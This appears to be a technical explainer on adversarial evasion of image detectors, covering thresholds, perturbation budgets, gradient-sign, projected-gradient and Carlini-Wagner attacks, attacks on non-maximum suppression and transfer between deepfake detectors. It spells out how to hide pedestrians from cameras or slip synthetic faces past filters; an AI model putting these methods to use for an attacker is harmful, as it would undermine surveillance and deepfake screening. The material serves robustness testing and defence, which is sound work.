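# Evading detectors with perturbed inputs, and defending them with confidence thresholds and noise-tolerant training

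## Detectors, scores and perturbed inputs

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input, usually a small change and most often to an image, that makes a machine-learning detector miss what it should find. A forger may retouch a synthetic portrait so that a platform's filter passes it as a photograph, or an intruder may alter a camera feed so that a surveillance system reports an empty yard. Operators have two common defenses. They can decline to act on low-confidence predictions, and they can train the model on noisy or deliberately damaged images so that small changes affect its predictions less. How well either defense works depends on what the detector outputs, where its threshold is set, and what the attacker knows and can change.

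### One score for the whole image

The simpler kind of detector, which includes deepfake detectors, gives each image a single score. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors to separate authentic faces from manipulated ones. The network first computes a logit, z, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), then converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90. This conversion does not guarantee that a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance that the image is synthetic.

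The detector reports an image when the score reaches the detection threshold. Here are ten invented images, half of them synthetic, and a threshold of 0.5:

| Image | Truth | Logit | Score | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | synthetic | 4.0 | 0.98 | correct report |
| B | synthetic | 2.2 | 0.90 | correct report |
| C | synthetic | 1.1 | 0.75 | correct report |
| D | synthetic | 0.3 | 0.57 | correct report |
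| E | synthetic | −0.8 | 0.31 | missed detection |
| F | real | 0.6 | 0.65 | false alarm |
| G | real | −0.4 | 0.40 | correctly passed |
| H | real | −1.5 | 0.18 | correctly passed |
| I | real | −2.5 | 0.08 | correctly passed |
| J | real | −4.0 | 0.02 | correctly passed |

Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm on F, but the detector then misses D as well as E. Lowering it to 0.3 catches every synthetic image but causes false alarms on both F and G. No threshold classifies all ten images correctly, because F, a real photograph, scores higher than D and E, which are synthetic. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

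An operator can also set a rejection threshold. If the system's confidence is below it, the system makes no decision and passes the image to another check, such as a human reviewer. With a threshold of 0.7 for either answer, D, E, F and G go to review and the other six decisions are correct, but a reviewer has to look at four of the ten images.

The difficulty of an attack depends on the distance between an image's logit and the logit of the detection threshold. Mamede and colleagues write this margin as m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where p(x) is the image's score, τ is the threshold and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the inverse of the sigmoid. The attack succeeds once m(x) falls below zero. Image B has a margin of 2.2 at a threshold of 0.5 but only 1.35 at a threshold of 0.7, so raising the threshold to flag fewer real photographs also makes the detector easier to evade. Under the review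 rule in the last paragraph, B's score would have to fall to 0.3 for the image to pass as real, a drop of about 3.05 in its logit.

Logits also show changes that are hard to see in the scores. Between A and B, the logit falls by 1.8 but the score falls only from 0.98 to 0.90, whereas a similar logit drop of 1.9 between C and E takes the score from 0.75 to 0.31. Someone who monitors only the scores could miss an attack that has already achieved a good part of the logit drop it needs.

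Mamede and colleagues compute the attack success rate only over the manipulated images that the detector caught before the attack, a convention that affects nearly every number in this field. In the table, those images are A to D. If a perturbation makes the detector miss B and D, the rate is 50%. E does not count because the detector already missed it before the attack.

### Many boxes, each with a score

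An object detector locates and classifies objects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pipeline, in which the network proposes many candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a size, an "objectness" probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each possible class. How these combine into a score varies by model. For YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the score as the product of three factors: the probability of the class given an object, the probability of an object, and the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The true box is available only in training, so the network estimates the overlap at run time.

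The detector then discards candidate boxes that score below the detection threshold. The remaining boxes still include duplicates, because neighbouring boxes tend to respond to the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates, working on each class separately. *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. It moves the highest-scoring box to the list of final detections, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a fixed limit, and repeats with the boxes that are left. Overlap is measured by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two of the detectors in that paper had a default limit of 0.3.

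Suppose a street camera's detector has a threshold of 0.5 and proposes five boxes. Three overlap on one pedestrian, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. Another is on a parked car, with a score of 0.70, and the last is on a bush wrongly labelled as a person, with a score of 0.12. The threshold removes the bush. Suppression keeps the 0.92 box and deletes the other two on the pedestrian, so the output is one person and one car. If an attacker lowers the 0.92 score to 0.40 and leaves the others alone, the pedestrian is still detected, because suppression now keeps the 0.85 box. To hide the pedestrian, the perturbation has to bring all three boxes under 0.5 at once.

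Suppression can lose objects even without an attacker. Bodla and colleagues show a picture with two confident horse detections, scored 0.95 and 0.8, whose boxes overlap heavily. Standard suppression discards the lower-scoring box, so if that box framed a second horse, the detector misses it. Their alternative, Soft-NMS, keeps the box but lowers its score, to 0.4 in their example. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still not report it.

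Some newer models skip suppression. DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture, and its descendants output a set of boxes without duplicates. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, train their latest YOLO model to give a single box per object, but they add that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on suppression. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, tabulates fourteen YOLO generations, twelve of which use it. Against a model without suppression, the attacker may have to lower the score of only one strong box, so a defender should know whether the model uses suppression before designing a test.

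### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a finished detector and leaves its parameters alone. In a poisoning attack, someone adds bad examples to the training data, such as synthetic faces labelled "real", and the detector learns the error. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) separates the two by what the attacker can influence, which is only test data in evasion but includes training data in poisoning. NIST, the US standards institute, also lists them as separate classes in the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Confidence thresholds and noise-tolerant training are defences against evasion, so a defender who suspects poisoning has to start by checking where the training data came from.

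### The perturbation budget

Researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to a picture. Without this limit, the problem would be meaningless, because an attacker could evade any face detector by replacing the picture with a grey rectangle.

A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. Mamede and colleagues use a budget of 8/255 for this norm, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Every value in the image can change by up to that much at once, and some can rise while others fall.

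The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and moving every one of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels pure white gives about the same length, but it changes each value in the square by far more than the L∞ budget allows. The two budgets therefore describe different attackers, and a result under one does not carry over to the other. Chow and colleagues list a third measure, L0, which is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

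None of these bounds covers everything an attacker might do. A printed patch on a jacket alters a small region as much as its designer likes. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, separate digital attacks, which edit pixels before they reach the model, from physical ones, which have to survive printing, lighting and a moving camera. Designers of physical attacks therefore optimise over many simulated views of the object and penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Other attacks change the image's content but keep it looking natural. Mamede and colleagues cite one that edits facial attributes inside the image generator, which can change many pixels by large amounts without looking like tampering. A budget of 8/255 is useful for comparing two defences under equal conditions, but a real attacker need not keep to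 it.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack on an object detector can hide objects (vanishing), create boxes where there is nothing (fabrication), or leave the boxes in place and change their labels (mislabelling). In one example from Chow and colleagues, a stop sign is labelled an umbrella while the detector still finds the person and the car in the same scenes. These attacks damage different statistics. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. *TOG* (2020), a paper on the same family of attacks, gives the example of a photograph of a person on a bicycle. The vanishing attack removes both objects and destroys recall, while the mislabelling attack keeps the boxes and lowers precision. A defender who tracks only one of the two statistics can therefore miss an attack. Nguyen and colleagues add a goal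 unrelated to accuracy, which is to slow the detector down by flooding non-maximum suppression with spurious boxes.

Against a whole-image detector, an attacker can only make a synthetic image pass as real or make a real photograph look synthetic and so discredit it. Most of the literature studies the first case.

An attacker must separately decide how far past the threshold to push a sample. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, pointed out that a defender can easily stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore aims for samples that the detector misclassifies with high confidence, which bears directly on any defence that rejects low-confidence answers.

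A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and can calculate which pixel changes lower the score. A black-box attacker has neither. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) sorts black-box attacks by whether the attacker uses the target's scores, only its decisions, or a surrogate model. In the surrogate case, called a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on their own model and sends the result to the target. The same paper calls white-box attacks largely unrealistic because deployed systems rarely expose their internals. That is true for most attackers, but defenders always have white-box access to their own detectors, and Biggio and Roli recommend using it to measure the worst case.

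They are also sceptical of the phrase "zero knowledge". Someone attacking a deepfake filter knows its task, knows that its input is pixels, and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on, which is often enough to build a passable surrogate.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to target it. For instance, if the system rejects low-confidence predictions, the attacker can optimise for high confidence. Adaptive attacks can be white-box or black-box. Attacks designed for undefended models do not test a defence well.

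### From spam filters to photographs

The problem is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word. In a talk that November, *Adversarial Classification*, Domingos (2004) warned that a classifier's performance can degrade rapidly after deployment as adversaries learn to defeat it, and that the only remedy at the time was to rebuild it repeatedly by hand.

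In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent on the classifier's output instead of guessing which words to change. Their main test was malware in PDF files, described by counts of keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so they limited the attack by the number of keywords added. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear classifier almost every time. Attacks computed on a surrogate classifier trained on only 100 files worked nearly as well. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because their output was almost flat far from the boundary, which stalled the search. When the researchers added a term that drew each file towards the legitimate ones, evasion rose because the search found evading files it had previously missed.

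In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest L2 change that would alter a network's answer, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. A car detector they attacked stopped recognising cars after the change. They also compared their perturbations with random noise on small networks that read handwritten digits. On one network, computed changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (a total L2 length of about 1.6 over 784 pixels) produced errors on every image. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, produced none, and noise of 0.3 produced errors on 5%. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability pockets around an image, which random sampling will rarely hit, so an attacker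 has to compute them.

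## Computing a perturbation that lowers a detector's score

An attacker computes a perturbation from the gradient of the logit with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit would change if that value increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Backpropagation computes all of these rates in a single backward pass. Engineers use the same procedure to adjust a neural network's parameters during training, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels.

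### A linear detector worked by hand

Take an invented detector for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. One synthetic image has a logit of 2, which gives it a score of 0.88, above the detection threshold of 0.5.

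The gradient here is just the list of weights. To lower the logit, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Changing one pixel by 0.02, about 5 of the 255 brightness levels, lowers the logit by only 0.0002. Changing all 10,000 pixels by that amount lowers it by 2, which brings the score down to the threshold. With the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the logit falls by 3.14. (This assumes that no pixel is so close to black or white that it cannot move the full distance.)

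| Change per pixel | Direction of each change | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | against the weight | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | against the weight | −1.14 | 0.24 |
| 8/255 | random | about 1.97 or 2.03 | 0.88 |

In the last row, each pixel changes by the same amount as in the row above, but the direction, darker or brighter, is random. About half of the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, which is 100 for 10,000 pixels, whereas n signs that all agree add up to n. The computed perturbation therefore moves the logit about √n = 100 times as far as the random one typically does. Random noise at this budget would have to move the logit 64 times as far as it typically does to reach the threshold.

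The factor grows with the size of the image. It is about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and 28 for the 784-pixel digit images that Szegedy and colleagues used. Their networks were not linear, so the factor is only a rough guide, but it fits what they found with random noise.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this arithmetic into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method:

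x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss that training minimises. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. For a synthetic image, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the logit. On the linear detector, the formula gives exactly the perturbation in the table, and no other perturbation within the same L∞ limit lowers the logit more. On a neural network, the formula only approximates the best perturbation, because the gradient describes the network only very close to x.

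The approximation was good enough to make the networks of the time misclassify most perturbed inputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a large budget of 0.25, which still leaves the digits readable because the pixels are nearly all black or white. One of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong classifications. The attack also raised the error rate of a logistic regression model, the same kind of model as the linear detector above, from 1.6% to 99% at telling 3s from 7s. Their best-known example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, uses a budget of only 0.007 on a photograph. The network's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

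### Projected gradient descent

A single large step relies on a gradient that may no longer hold by the end of the step. Many units in a neural network output zero until their input passes a certain level, so a small change to the image can switch some units on and others off, and the best direction for the next change is then different. Projected gradient descent takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It works as follows:

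1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its clean value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from another random point, and keep the most damaging result.

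As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where L is the loss and Π, the projection, stands for the clipping. On the linear detector, with a step of 2/255 and a start at the clean image, each step lowers the logit by 0.78. The image evades detection after three steps and reaches the edge of the budget after four, and clipping cancels any further step. The result is identical to the one-step attack, because the gradient of a linear detector is the same everywhere.

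Extra steps make the attack stronger on real networks, especially on hardened ones, which are trained to resist perturbations. Mądry and colleagues attacked a hardened network that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. On their hardened MNIST network, the error rate was 4.4% under the one-step attack and 10.7% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, so testing with the one-step attack alone would have missed more than half of the errors.

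They also give a case where a one-step test produced an impossible result. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy under the gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.7. With a budget of just over 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. Damaging perturbations therefore existed within the 0.7 budget, but the one-step method failed to find them.

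More steps do not guarantee that the search finds the worst perturbation, because it can stop where every small move lowers the loss, even if a far more damaging point lies elsewhere. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, yet their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, but granted that there might be isolated, much worse points that gradient methods cannot find. A defender can run a smaller version of this check by adding steps and restarts until the measured accuracy stops falling.

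### The smallest perturbation that works

Projected gradient descent answers whether an attacker with a given budget can evade the detector. A defender may also want to know how much change evasion takes for each image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for that minimum by treating the size of the perturbation as part of what they minimise:

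minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The term ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation δ. The function f is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero when it succeeds, and the constant c sets how much success counts against size. For a classifier with many classes, f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the class the attacker wants, cut off at zero. For a detector with a single score, it is the margin from the detection threshold, cut off at zero in the same way. (The authors include a parameter, κ, that demands a confident error instead of a bare one.)

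The linear detector shows what c does. Its weight vector has an L2 length of 1, so the most efficient perturbation of length d lowers the logit from 2 to 2 − d, and the attacker minimises d² + c(2 − d). With c = 1, the minimum is at d = 0.5, where the logit is 1.5 and the detector still reports the image. The attack first succeeds at c = 4, where d reaches 2 and the logit reaches 0. On a neural network nobody knows the right value of c in advance, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest one that works. The attack fails if c is too small, and if c is far too large the search moves quickly to any misclassification, regardless of how large a change it needs.

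All the weights of this detector have the same magnitude, so the L2 attack and the gradient-sign attack find the same perturbation. If half of the weights instead had a magnitude of 0.01 and the other half 0.001, the two perturbations would differ. The gradient-sign attack would have to change every pixel by 0.036 to reach the threshold, which gives an L2 length of 3.64. The smallest L2 perturbation would change the pixels with large weights by 0.040 and the others by 0.004, for a length of 2.81. The L2 perturbation is shorter, but its largest change to any pixel is bigger, so a defender should choose the attack that minimizes whichever of these measures is limited.

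Much of the method's strength comes from its choice of f and the way it keeps pixel values valid. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the best produced perturbations about a third as large as the worst did. The best versions used logits rather than scores, because scores hardly change when the model is confident. A small decrease in the logit changes the score about 5,500 times less at a logit of 10 than at a logit of 0. In their experiments, the average gradient of one score-based version was about one millionth near the clean image and one half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suited the whole search. They also replaced each pixel with a function of an unbounded variable, ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the search can change w freely without producing an invalid image.

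Image files store brightness in whole levels, so perturbations this small can fail after rounding. On the original linear detector, the minimum change of 0.02 per pixel is 5.1 levels. Rounding that to 5 leaves the logit at 0.04 and the score at 0.51, so the detector still catches the image. To evade it, the attacker has to change about a tenth of the pixels by 6 levels instead of 5. Carlini and Wagner repaired such failures by adjusting one pixel at a time, and they counted an attack as successful only if it survived rounding. A test that skips rounding can overstate an attack's success.

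They compared their attacks with the one-step gradient-sign attack on undefended networks, using a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack reached the target class for only 51% of images, even though they tried many budgets for each image. An iterated gradient-sign attack and their own L∞ attack both succeeded every time, and the largest change to any value averaged 0.014 for the iterated attack and 0.013 for theirs. Their L2 attack also always succeeded, with perturbations of average length 0.33. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one and a half brightness levels.

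This strength requires more computing time. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each value, although most searches came close to their final result within 1,000 steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* describes the method as generally more powerful than the gradient-sign attack but more computationally demanding. The size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since the search may miss a smaller one. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) examines that gap by comparing the attack's distances with provably minimal ones for ten images and every wrong label. Under a fixed perturbation budget, the method has no clear advantage over projected gradient descent. When Mądry and colleagues ran 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss on their hardened CIFAR-10 network,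 accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps of their own attack.

### Why trained networks have this weakness

Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are as fragile as the linear detector. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Engineers favour components that behave linearly because they make networks easier to train, but a nearly linear function of many inputs adds up many tiny changes into a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues cite the success of their fast one-step attack as evidence. They do not think the weakness is inevitable, because a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image, though nothing in ordinary training makes it learn such a function.

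Carlini and Wagner found some support for this view. They moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 clean images to its adversarial version and recorded the target class's logit along the way. The logit changed almost in proportion to the distance travelled, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a clean image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The researchers found that the two lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. They conclude that the explanation's basic assumption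 is false.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a logit can change its slope a little at many region boundaries and still fall in nearly a straight line overall. The second result rules out exact linearity, but the first suggests that the logit is approximately linear over the short distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack travels. The approximation gets worse over longer distances. Mądry and colleagues found that larger perturbations aligned less closely with the gradient at the clean image, and some even pointed partly against it.

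Linearity also does not explain why training puts so much weight on patterns that a faint change can reverse. A second explanation is that these patterns help predict the label. Suppose an image generator leaves a faint checkerboard texture in every face it produces. A deepfake detector trained only for accuracy will learn to rely on that texture, because it is a reliable cue on ordinary images. An attacker can then cancel the texture with an equally faint perturbation and leave the face unchanged.

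Researchers call such patterns useful non-robust features. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) uses this idea to interpret a defence that places an extra component in front of a classifier. The paper uses Carlini and Wagner's attack to measure how large a perturbation has to be with and without the component. It concludes that the component mainly changes which fragile features an attack exploits, rather than simply changing the size of the perturbation needed. This is an interpretation of one defence and does not test the explanation directly.

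The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how small changes add up and the other concerns which patterns they act on. Researchers have not settled how much of the weakness each one explains. The answer matters to a defender because a detector that learns to ignore fragile features may become less accurate on clean images if those features carry real information.

### Hiding an object from every candidate box

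Since one visible box is enough to reveal an object, a suitable loss adds up the margins of all the boxes over it:

L(δ) = Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ(x + δ) − logit(τ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of box i and τ is the threshold. For the pedestrian in the street-camera example, whose boxes score 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, the margins at a threshold of 0.5 are 2.44, 1.73 and 0.41, and the loss is 4.58. The loss reaches zero only when all three boxes are at or below the threshold. Taking the maximum with zero removes a box from the sum once it is hidden. Without the maximum, the search could keep lowering the score of a hidden box while another box stayed visible.

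*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents an early attack of this kind, dense adversary generation. The attack assigns each box a wrong label and minimises the sum, over all boxes, of the true label's logit minus the wrong label's logit. At every step, it computes the gradient only for the boxes that the detector still labels correctly. It scales the resulting change so that the largest change to any pixel value is half a brightness level, then adds it to the image. It repeats this until the detector labels no box correctly, or for at most 150 steps. Xie, Wang and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random in their experiments. A defender who wants to test for missed objects can use "background" as the wrong label for every box.

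Xie and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector in which one part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object and another part classifies them. Perturbing the image changes the proposals, so the detector may classify the new ones correctly even if the attack fooled it on all the old ones. Xie and colleagues solved this by attacking many more proposals. They raised the overlap limit for suppressing duplicates from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, and then kept those with some overlap with a true object and some confidence for its class. With so many proposals, almost any new one lies within a few pixels of one already attacked.

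They measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), a summary of detection accuracy over all classes in which 100% is perfect. One version of Faster R-CNN fell from 72.1% on clean images to 3.4% on perturbed ones. When they randomly shuffled the values of each perturbation before adding it to the same image, the mAP was 72.0%. Shuffling moves the changes without altering their values, so the drop depends on where each change falls, as it did with the linear detector.

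### Attacks on objectness

An attacker can also target the objectness score directly. In YOLOv3, for example, the confidence of a box is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, and the detector discards every box whose objectness is below a preset limit. If a box has an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.95 for the class "person", its confidence is 0.86. Lowering the objectness to 0.5 reduces the confidence to 0.48, even if the class probability, which assumes that the box contains an object, stays the same.

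Detectors learn by minimising a weighted sum of losses for the class, objectness and position of each box. Most attacks on detectors reuse these losses, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. An attacker can lower the objectness of candidate boxes to hide objects or raise it to create false ones. To make the detector mislabel an object, the attacker minimises the training loss with the wrong label in place of the true one. An untargeted attack maximises the whole training loss. TOG, the family of attacks that includes the bicycle example, has versions for all four goals.

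Some detectors have no separate objectness score, so the attacker lowers the class scores and raises the background score. In a two-stage detector, the attacker can also lower the objectness of the proposals so that the second stage never processes the region containing the object.

### Daedalus: defeating duplicate suppression

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, attack non-maximum suppression itself. Suppression deletes only boxes that overlap, so their perturbation reduces the overlap.

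Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels on the same car, with centres 10 pixels apart horizontally, share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000. Their overlap is 0.6, so a detector with an overlap limit of 0.5 deletes one. If a perturbation shrinks both boxes to 8 by 8 pixels around the same centres, they no longer touch and the detector reports both. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes for every image, so a successful attack can cover the picture with false detections.

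The boxes must also have high enough scores to survive the detection threshold, so each version of the Daedalus loss has a term that pushes their confidence towards 1. The versions differ in how they reduce overlap. The most direct one minimises the overlap between every pair of boxes, which for 10,647 boxes could mean about 57 million pairs. A second shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart, which also requires comparing pairs. The cheapest only shrinks them:

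average over boxes of (confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

Wang and colleagues combine this loss with a penalty on the perturbation's size, and they borrow the tanh variable and the search for c from Carlini and Wagner. They report that the attack raised the false positive rate to 99.9% and reduced mAP to zero. The detector may still have a box on the real pedestrian, but an operator could not pick it out from the false ones. This attack works by defeating non-maximum suppression, so it does not apply to a model without that step.

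### Measured effects on two common detectors

Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because papers use different models, images and budgets. Nguyen and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions, using 5,000 COCO photographs of everyday scenes, a budget of 10/255, and either one step or ten. The table gives mAP after three of the TOG attacks, which they reimplemented from the original description.

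| Attack | YOLOv3, one step | YOLOv3, ten steps | Faster R-CNN, one step | Faster R-CNN, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 52.8% | 52.8% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Untargeted | 45.0% | 21.7% | 48.3% | 25.8% |
| Hiding objects | 39.9% | 32.1% | 44.8% | 40.2% |
| Creating false objects | 45.6% | 38.3% | 51.4% | 45.0% |

Ten steps of the untargeted attack removed more than half of each detector's accuracy. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced YOLOv3's mAP by only 2.8% of its clean value and Faster R-CNN's by 5.9%. The table's relative drop of 14.8% for false objects on Faster R-CNN after ten steps is doubtful, because the fall it reports, from 58.1% to 45.0%, is a relative drop of 22.5%.

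With a single step, the attack that hides objects lowered both detectors' mAP the most. The untargeted attack overtook it only with more steps, so a one-step test would have ranked the attacks in the wrong order. mAP also favours the untargeted attack because it reflects every kind of error. For the operator of a security camera, who cares mostly about missed people, recall on that class would be a better measure.

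The attacks are fast enough for routine testing. On an older consumer graphics card, ten steps of the untargeted attack took 0.85 seconds per image on YOLOv3 and 3.9 seconds on Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which dense adversary generation and Daedalus took from one minute to more than ten.

Newer detectors seemed more robust in a separate test on 500 of the images. DETR, the transformer-based detector, lost only 8.0% of its mAP when the attacker had full access to the model, though this small loss may be due more to the attack than to the detector. The attack, EBAD, was designed to work on unseen models and is a weak test of a model the attacker can see. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 22.8%, while the untargeted TOG attack lowered it by about 59% on the full image set.

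## Evading a deployed detector without seeing inside it

Most attackers cannot see inside the model they want to evade, so they either craft inputs that fool a surrogate model and may also fool the target, or use the target's outputs on test images to guide the attack. An attacker hiding a physical object must also account for the camera, which may see the object from any angle, at any distance and in any light.

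### Why a perturbation carries over

A transfer attack works better the more the surrogate and the target rely on the same patterns. The linear detector from the previous section has 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and gives a synthetic image a logit of 2. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has weights of the same size, but their signs match the target's at only 70% of the pixels. A perturbation computed on the surrogate then lowers the target's logit at 7,000 pixels and raises it at 3,000. With a budget of 8/255, the net drop is about 1.25, which is 40% of the 3.14 that a white-box attacker would achieve. The score falls from 0.88 to 0.68, so the detector still reports the image as synthetic.

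The attacker can do better by combining several surrogates, in what researchers call an ensemble attack. If five surrogates each match the target on 70% of the pixels and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote on which way to change each pixel is right for 84% of the pixels. The logit then drops by 2.11, which is enough to evade detection. Real surrogates often share training data and make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

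### Transfer between sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues measured how much the resemblance between surrogate and target matters. Their 60 detectors cover every combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces. They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images using each detector as the surrogate and tested the results on the other 59, giving 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. They set each detector's threshold separately, using other images, to balance false alarms and missed fakes.

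They used two attacks, both with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes a version of projected gradient descent. The other attack uses a Carlini-Wagner-style loss, averaged over copies of the image that are slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. It also aims for a logit 1 below the threshold, so that there is some margin for error on an unfamiliar model. The table gives the mean success rate over all targets.

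| Where the perturbation comes from | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner style |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| One other detector, on average | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| The best of the dissimilar detectors, for each image | 29.7% | 62.6% |
| The best of all other detectors, for each image | 91.9% | 90.0% |

A dissimilar detector here has a different architecture from the target and was not trained on the target's full set of manipulated images. If the attacker can use either attack with any of these surrogates, the success rate is 64.5%.

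The bottom two rows assume an attacker who always knows which perturbed version will work, so Mamede and colleagues call them upper bounds. To reach 64.5%, an attacker would have to prepare 60 to 80 versions of each image and find out whether any of them passes. With a single upload and an arbitrary surrogate, the attacker would get about the average results of 7% and 20%. This difference is a good reason for operators to limit how many near-identical images one user can test.

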